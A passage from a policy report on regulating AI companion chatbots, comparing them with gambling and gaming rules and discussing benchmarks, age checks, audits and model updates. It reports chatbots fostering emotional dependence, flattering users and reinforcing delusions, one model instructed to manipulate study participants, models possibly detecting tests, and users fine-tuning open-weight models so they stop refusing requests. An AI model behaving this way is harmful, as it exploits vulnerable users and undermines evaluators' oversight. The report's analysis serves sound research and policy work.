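| Relies on others for money after losing | Rare, since most subscriptions are cheap |

Some of these criteria mean less when the activity is a conversation. Many people open a companion app because they are distressed, and the comfort they get is a reason to use it. People falling in love are also often preoccupied with someone and upset by their absence. To make this point satirically, Liam Satchell and colleagues (2021) reworded questionnaires on social media addiction to ask about spending time with friends. The usual scoring methods classed 69% of their 807 participants as addicted to their friends.

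Researchers who use loose criteria can therefore find addiction almost anywhere. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They looked for six components of behavioural addiction proposed by the gambling researcher Mark Griffiths: salience (the activity dominates a person's life), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. Romantic companions were often associated with mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to daily life was more common with companions that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). If that is right, laws that apply only to romantic companions miss the kinds that more often disrupt daily life.

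But the researchers inferred all this from posts and diagnosed nobody. They also relabelled tolerance (needing more of something to get the same effect) as "attachment to chatbot", although a person can be attached to something without needing more and more of it. From the largest community, they took only popular posts, which probably favoured dramatic stories. The study shows what some users complain about, but it can't show how common the complaints are.

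The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder would be a better model. It requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite harm, normally for at least a year. It does not depend on whether the activity is pleasant or comforting. Some companion users would probably meet an equivalent definition, since people describe failed attempts to quit and damaged relationships. But no medical body recognises such a disorder, and none of the trials measured whether users met all three conditions. It is therefore reasonable to call what some individuals report "addiction", but premature to say that companion chatbots generally cause it.

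### Who is at risk

Lonely people seem most at risk from companion chatbots, but they may also have the most to gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion users had higher well-being than non-users, and the difference was largest among the very lonely.

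*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, may help reconcile these results. Those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human contacts. Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. All these findings are correlations, but they suggest that a rule keeping lonely adults away from companion chatbots could exclude the people who benefit most, and that regulators should look for loss of control instead.

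Fang and colleagues also found that people who had used companion chatbots before the trial, or who trusted the chatbot more, were more emotionally dependent by the end. People who tended to form strong attachments to others were more likely to become lonely. The researchers present these possible warning signs as ideas for further study, because they tested many traits at once and some will have stood out by chance.

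Gambling losses and the use of chatbots for company are both concentrated among a small share of users. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers, a small minority of players, accounted for about 40% of spending on gaming machines. In the survey that preceded Kirk and colleagues' trial, a third of British adults had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Jason Phang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran automated checks on more than three million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In a survey, the heaviest users reported more signs of dependence.

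That does not show that harm is concentrated in the same people, because an hour with a chatbot does no fixed amount of harm, whereas a gambling machine takes a fixed share of stakes on average. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long trial, people who sent more messages got slightly more relief. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people became less lonely when they went without AI. The improvement did not depend on how much time they had spent on it each day, but it was larger for those who had held an account for longer. A regulator who used hours to identify people in trouble would find some of them, but would also flag many contented users.

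The evidence so far fits two patterns of harm. Sycophancy and lost human contact seem to harm ordinary users slightly, while suicide and delusion are rare but catastrophic. Gambling regulators mostly deal with a pattern in between, in which a sizeable minority lose a lot. A similar minority may exist among companion chatbot users, but researchers have not yet measured it.

### A trial among people who already have companions

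Researchers would have to study established users to find out whether companions cause dependence and harm, because a month with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor substitute for a year of regular use. They could randomly divide regular users of an app such as Replika into three groups for six months. The first group would carry on as before. The second would use a version without pleas to stay, paid relationship levels or reminders to return. The third would give the companion up gradually, with a person to call if they found it hard. This study would test both of Knox and colleagues' comparisons.

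The researchers would measure loneliness and time spent with other people, and ask friends or relatives as well as the users. They would also record who tried to cut down and failed, and how much sleep, work or money people lost because of their chatbot use. They would need about 800 people in each group to detect an effect on loneliness as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, assuming that people's loneliness at the start is a good guide to their loneliness at the end. They would need about four times as many to find out whether the effect differed by that much between heavy and light users.

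The most attached users would be the least likely to volunteer for a trial that requires giving up AI. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would do so for $40 a week, and someone in love with a companion might refuse $400. Researchers could offer randomly chosen sums and see who accepts. The amount people demand would be a useful measure of attachment, and higher offers would bring in some of the users earlier trials missed.

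A trial would be harder to justify for teenagers, but Character.AI created something close to one when it barred minors from its characters. Researchers could compare users a few months under 18 with users a few months over, who should be alike in most ways except their access to the characters. Some of the younger users will have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would weaken the comparison without ruining it. Those who did lose a companion might feel worse at first even if they were better off later, so researchers would have to start surveying users within days of the loss and continue for months.

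## Can these rules be enforced on a product that talks freely and keeps changing?

Even with good evidence that companion chatbots harm people, officials would still need a way to make companies obey a rule. Regulators of older products have four advantages. A pill or a gambling machine stays the same after someone has tested it. Inspectors can measure a quantity, such as a dose or a stake. Sellers often need a licence and trade from known premises, such as a pharmacy or a betting shop. And most countries have few enough broadcasters, drug makers or machine manufacturers for one agency to watch them all.

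Chatbots partly meet the last two conditions, because a handful of companies build the leading models and Apple's and Google's app stores distribute most mobile apps. They meet the first two less well. This is a bigger problem for certification than for fines, because a certificate requires the product to stay the same.

### How a laboratory certifies a gambling machine

In many countries a manufacturer must send a new gambling machine to an independent laboratory before a casino may install it. *How Casino Games are Tested*, published by GLI, one of the largest of these laboratories, describes the tests. Engineers check the locks, the banknote reader and the meters that record stakes and payouts. They test the random number generator and confirm that the machine keeps its records through a power cut. Then they build their own simulation of the game from its source code, rules and mathematical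 documents, and run it billions of times to check that the return to player matches the design and meets the legal minimum, which is 80% in some places and 85% in others. They also force rare results, such as a jackpot, to check that the machine pays what it advertises.

The laboratory needs so many games because payouts vary widely:

**typical error = spread of payouts ÷ √(number of games)**

Suppose the payouts on a £1 spin have a standard deviation of £10. After 10,000 spins, the measured return would typically be wrong by 10 percentage points, too much for the measurement to be useful. After a billion spins, it would typically be wrong by about 0.03 percentage points.

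Other bodies check the laboratory. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) lists the British regulations against which GLI's UK laboratory may test machines. The certificate covers the version the laboratory examined. If the maker later modifies the software, Ontario's regulator, the AGCO, may require a new independent review of the source code, according to its *Gaming Device Control Programs*. Because changing a single character in the software changes its digital fingerprint, inspectors can also compute the fingerprint of the software in a machine on the casino floor and compare it with that of the approved version.

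The laboratory checks the features that regulators have named, not whether a machine is addictive, so regulators have to choose the right features. A laboratory could check some features of companion apps in much the same way, such as whether notifications are off by default or whether a user can buy a random draw of cards, but the conversation itself is much harder to certify.

### Changing the model and keeping the name

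A company can change how its chatbot behaves by retraining the model, rewriting its hidden instructions, adjusting a safety filter or sending some questions to a different model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine AI companies disclose about such changes. All nine dated or numbered their model versions, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering users was the one in the company's safety report. DeepSeek kept the same model name in use from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restricted or might discourage outside testing.

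Even an announced update can confuse an inspector. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT in August 2026 but kept the July version in two other products, so two models with the same name were in use at once.

These differences can be large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app and through the programming interface that software developers use. Most automated tests use the programming interface because it is cheaper. An AI model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the app, and was 40 times less likely to refer the user to outside help. For GPT-5, the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. When the researchers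 tested GPT-5 through the programming interface again two months later, under the same model name, the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed.

A regulator could require companies to keep a copy of every version, with a digital fingerprint and the dates it was in use, so that investigators could test the version a particular user talked to. Freezing the approved version would be a mistake, because a company that learns its chatbot is helping people plan overdoses should be able to fix it without waiting for a laboratory to test the change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest instead that certain changes should trigger disclosure or new tests, including a measurable shift in behaviour or the replacement of an important component.

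### Tests for manipulation and dependence

Testers can run thousands of conversations with a chatbot and count how often it does something undesirable. The broadest attempt so far, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), lists 809 behaviours, some desirable and some harmful, with scenarios to test for each. One AI model then played a teenager or an adult for up to six turns and pressed the chatbot to misbehave. Another AI model checked the transcript for the behaviour.

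Across 48,540 conversations with ten models, the chatbots avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the conversations that tested for one. They did worse on twelve signs of fostering emotional dependence, such as claiming to have feelings or undermining the user's other relationships, which they avoided in only 35.0% of the relevant tests. In one conversation, a simulated user felt unheard by a sister, and Gemini 3.7 Flash eventually called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

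The chatbots invited the user to continue or come back in all but 1.7% of conversations. How worrying this is depends largely on what counts as an invitation. A doctor who says "let me know how you get on" is not usually trying to make a patient dependent.

When the automated judge read each transcript three times, it gave the same verdict every time in 82.5% of cases, and it agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3%. That is good enough for research, but a company that lost its licence would object that most experts disagreed with about one verdict in six. The experts also disagreed with each other. On four behaviours that several of them rated, pairs of experts reached the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found only moderate agreement between their two human graders.

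Even with a perfect judge, the failure rates would not show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use, because the scenarios are stress tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives a similar warning about the company's own tests, which include one for emotional reliance. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests and cut pollution during them, but a chatbot could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

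The link between what a chatbot says and what happens to people is weaker still. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, or read cards that argued for one side. The researchers gave one version of the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another version had the same goal, but its instructions told it not to deceive and did not mention these tactics.

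In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's, but the two did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's views or got them to act. A regulator who counted manipulative replies would have rated the first version more than three times as bad. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong whatever its results might accept that rating, but a law that requires proof of harm could not rely on it. The results in India also usually differed from those in the other two countries, so safety tests done in Britain might not show how a product affects people in India.

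### When a model plays the user

Experiments on thousands of people are too slow and expensive to repeat after every update, so most tests use simulated users. These have so far been poor substitutes for people. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared simulated users with people who had read the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. Even the best simulated user's estimates of how often people relied on the AI were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. They used fairly old models, and newer ones may do better.

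*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people asking an AI for help with the same tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, varied less, and objected less often when something went wrong. In a similar comparison, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

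Running more simulations does not solve this. Simulating a billion games brings a laboratory closer to a gambling machine's true return because the simulation follows the machine's own rules. But if simulated users are calmer than real ones, more conversations will only measure more precisely how the chatbot treats calm people. A six-turn conversation also cannot reproduce a year of evenings with a companion chatbot. These tests are therefore most useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot and choosing which one to investigate, and are not yet a sound basis for passing or failing a product.

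### Checking how old users are

Rules for children don't require the chatbot to stay the same, but companies have to know which users are children. They can ask users their age, estimate it from their behaviour or face, or check an identity document. California will combine several methods. As Eichen and Leong explain, phones and computers will collect an age when someone sets up an account, then send each app the user's age range (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). This range will be only as accurate as the age the family entered. It also won't reach chatbots opened in a web browser. For those, California's proposed rules would accept facial estimates or identity documents but not a typed date of birth.

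Age estimates are wrong most often for people near the age limit. In a trial that the Australian government commissioned in 2025, face-scanning tools guessed people's ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases, according to the broadcaster ABC. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 9-year-old from a 30-year-old, but the software may not distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as the times of day they are active and how long they have had an account. Adults misclassified as teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults.

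If a chatbot had ten million users, one million of them children, a system that missed 12% of the children and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would give 120,000 children the adult version. It would also flag 450,000 adults, about a third of everyone it flagged, and they would have to use the children's version or prove their age. A company can catch more children by flagging doubtful cases, but then more adults have to hand over a document or a picture of their face.

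Collecting identity documents to check age puts users' privacy at risk even if most companies are careful. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which people had sent in to appeal against decisions about their age. A leak from a companion app could be worse, because it might connect a name and a face to intimate conversations. Estimating age from behaviour avoids the need for documents, but requires the company to analyse what users do and sometimes what they say.

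### Australia's early results

Australia has the most ambitious age rule in force. Since 10 December 2025, major social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million and have restricted more than five million accounts, according to The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026).

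The results after three months were modest. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed about 1,000 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents. Its *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. An earlier eSafety survey found a larger fall, from 49.7% to 31.3%, but those figures appear to come from parents, who may not know about every account. In the later survey, the share of parents who were unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

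Children kept their accounts easily. When eSafety asked why they still had one, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly. Just over a third (37.1%) had listed their age as 16 or above. Few had used a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that testers opened 50 accounts with a stated age of 16 and that nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof.

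A separate study followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and 9% to 29%, depending on the platform, used someone else's.

So far, Australia has mostly shown what happens when platforms barely check users' ages. Children may find more workarounds once platforms check properly, and their use of borrowed accounts suggests what those might be. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so there is little sign yet that the ban has sent them to chatbots instead.

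### China's limits on video games

One advantage of a time limit is that companies can measure how long someone uses a product. In November 2019 China limited people under 18 to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays. David Zendle and colleagues tested whether this reduced heavy play in *No Evidence That Chinese Playtime Mandates Reduced Heavy Gaming in One Segment of the Video Games Industry* (2023). They analysed more than seven billion hours of play from over two billion accounts in China, and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

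Heavy play did not fall overall. An account was 14% more likely to show heavy play in a given week after the limit than before, an increase the researchers considered too small to matter. But their records did not include players' ages. Most heavy players may have been adults, whom the rule did not cover, so the study could have missed a real reduction among children.

In 2021 China tightened the limit to one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Zendle's study did not cover that change. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of the time people spent on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. But Tencent could count only the players it had identified as minors, so a child playing on a grandmother's account was counted as an adult. Tencent has used face scans to catch some of these children.

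A chatbot company could count minutes just as easily. But California's two-hour daily limit for children will apply to each operator separately, so a child who uses chatbots from three companies could spend six hours a day with them. Only the phone's operating system, or a parent, could add up the time.

### Belgium's ban on loot boxes

In 2018 Belgium's gambling regulator declared paid loot boxes, which are random draws of virtual items in video games, illegal gambling if sold without a licence. Some large companies stopped selling them there. But Leon Xiao found in *Breaking Ban* (2023) that 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Belgium in 2022 still made money from random draws. The share was 80.2% among games that the app store rated suitable for players aged 12 and over.

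Belgium had a clear rule about a feature that anyone can find by playing the game. The rule failed because hundreds of companies, many of them abroad, sold through an app store that kept listing their games, and the regulator did not pursue them. Xiao warned that such a ban can reward companies that ignore it, since they take customers from those that obey. The ban may also give parents a false sense of security.

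Despite the failure, Brazil passed a law in 2025 that bans loot boxes in games that children are likely to use. In the Netherlands, however, the highest administrative court cancelled the regulator's €10 million penalty against the games company EA in 2022, ruling that the random packs in its football game were not a separate game of chance.

A ban on random card draws in companion apps would face the same difficulty as Belgium's ban. Regulators could ask Apple and Google to refuse apps that include them, much as licensing authorities control what a betting shop may install. Checking two app stores is more realistic than pursuing several hundred small developers, but the arrangement would give the stores a lot of power over what adults may use.

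### Auditors, incident reports and fines

An audit can work on a product that keeps changing if the company keeps records. An independent auditor would need the history of model versions and hidden instructions, a sample of conversations, and the results of the company's own experiments. The experiments may be the most revealing. If a company tested two farewell messages and chose the one that kept lonely users online longer, an auditor could learn more from that decision than from thousands of simulated conversations.

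However, users did not agree to let strangers read their conversations. Auditors could reduce the intrusion by running searches inside the company's systems and taking away only totals, such as how often a companion pleaded with users who said goodbye. Before reading individual transcripts, they could remove names or obtain consent.

Audits can also become a formality. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. A law on chatbots would need to specify which products require an audit and let a public agency choose or reject the auditor.

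Hospitals, coroners and families could send incident reports to a public health agency, and companies could add the relevant conversations and model versions. Such reports work best for distinctive events. From July 2027, California's first chatbot law will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An increase would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users were in distress or that the company had become better at noticing distress.

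Fines require proof of a breach and a company within the regulator's reach. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages. It fined the company €5 million in 2025. The authority could rely on the missing age checks and an inadequate legal basis for using personal data, so it did not have to prove that anyone had become dependent on the chatbot. Such breaches will often be easier to prove than psychological harm.

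### Taking a companion away

Withdrawing a chatbot or one of its features takes only an update, but can hurt users who are attached to the chatbot. In February 2023, the month of the Italian order, Luka removed erotic role play from Replika. Many users said their companions had become cold and no longer seemed like the same characters. Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode through Reddit posts and experiments in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Users who believed their companion's identity had changed were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

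A company can also cause distress through less obvious changes. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who relied heavily on companion chatbots, found that familiar wording, emojis and punctuation helped users recognise a character. A new model could change these while leaving the account and old conversations intact. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes earlier research in which Replika users felt intense loss after the company abruptly changed or ended their relationships with the chatbot.

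OpenAI ran into the same problem with a general assistant. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but many users complained, and within days it brought the model back for paying users. It permanently retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If ChatGPT had 800 million users at the time, that would be about 800,000 people.

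OpenAI also had good reasons to replace GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues found that, in the ChatGPT app, it showed three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5, including flattery and the reinforcement of delusions. Some of the qualities users missed may have made the model dangerous.

Character.AI gradually withdrew open-ended chats from minors in November 2025, first limiting them to two hours a day and then reducing the limit over several weeks. Regulators could require a similar transition for other products and let users save their conversations. They could also order a company to remove harmful behaviour while keeping the character's name, memories and way of speaking. If a feature encourages suicide, though, the company should act at once and offer support afterwards. The reports of grief come mostly from people who chose to post or speak about it, so they show that withdrawal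 can hurt people, but not how many.

### Foreign apps and models at home

Some users will look for a product that the rules do not reach. Gambling regulators have long dealt with this problem on foreign websites, and have learned to block payments. Norway, for example, bars its banks from processing payments to unlicensed gambling companies. A government could also block payments to a foreign companion app that charges a subscription, but this would not stop a free app that earns its money from advertising or personal data.

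A rule can still be useful when some users switch to illegal products. Sweden's gambling regulator estimated that licensed companies took about 85% of online gambling in 2024. Most people prefer the legal version because it is easier to find and pay for, as long as it is not much worse. The same may be true of companion chatbots, which is a reason to remove harmful features rather than everything that users enjoy.

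Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download the files and run the model on a home computer. No company sees the conversations, checks the user's age or installs an update, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also train a downloaded model further so that it stops refusing requests. Drug regulators face a similar problem when chemists alter a banned molecule. By the end of 2024 the EU's drugs agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances. But a model is easier to copy and run than a new drug is to make and sell, because it needs only storage space and a reasonably powerful computer rather than a laboratory, a supply of chemicals and a dealer.

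People who move to these models may end up with a worse companion. In tests by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash avoided harmful behaviour in 29.8% of the relevant conversations, compared with 68.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The other open-weight models scored between 38.7% and 50.5%. But when someone runs a model at home, no company is selling them a subscription or choosing farewell messages to keep them online. Running a model also takes some technical skill, so for now people will probably get around a rule more often by using a foreign website where they tick a box marked "I am over 18".

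| Tool | Does the product have to stay the same? | What must officials be able to measure or prove? | Whom must they be able to reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting features such as notifications or card draws | No, if inspectors repeat the check after updates | Whether the feature is present, which is easy to see | The developer or the app store |
| Testing conversations before release | Yes, and chatbots seldom do | Manipulation or dependence, which current tests measure only indirectly | The developer, who must supply the version that users will get |
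| Age assurance | No | Age, with most errors near the limit | Every operator, including websites |
| Time limits | No | Minutes, which are easy to count for one account but not across several apps | Every operator, or the maker of the operating system |
| Banning a type of chatbot | No | Whether a product fits the definition | Sellers, app stores and payment companies |
| Audits | No, if the company keeps old versions | What the company knew, tested and changed | A company with complete records |
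| Incident reports | No, if the company keeps old versions | Distinctive events such as suicides, with transcripts | Companies, hospitals, coroners and families |
| Recall | No | A defect serious enough to outweigh the distress of withdrawal | Someone who controls the software, which rules out models at home |
| Fines | No | A breach of a clear duty | A company with money or customers in the country |
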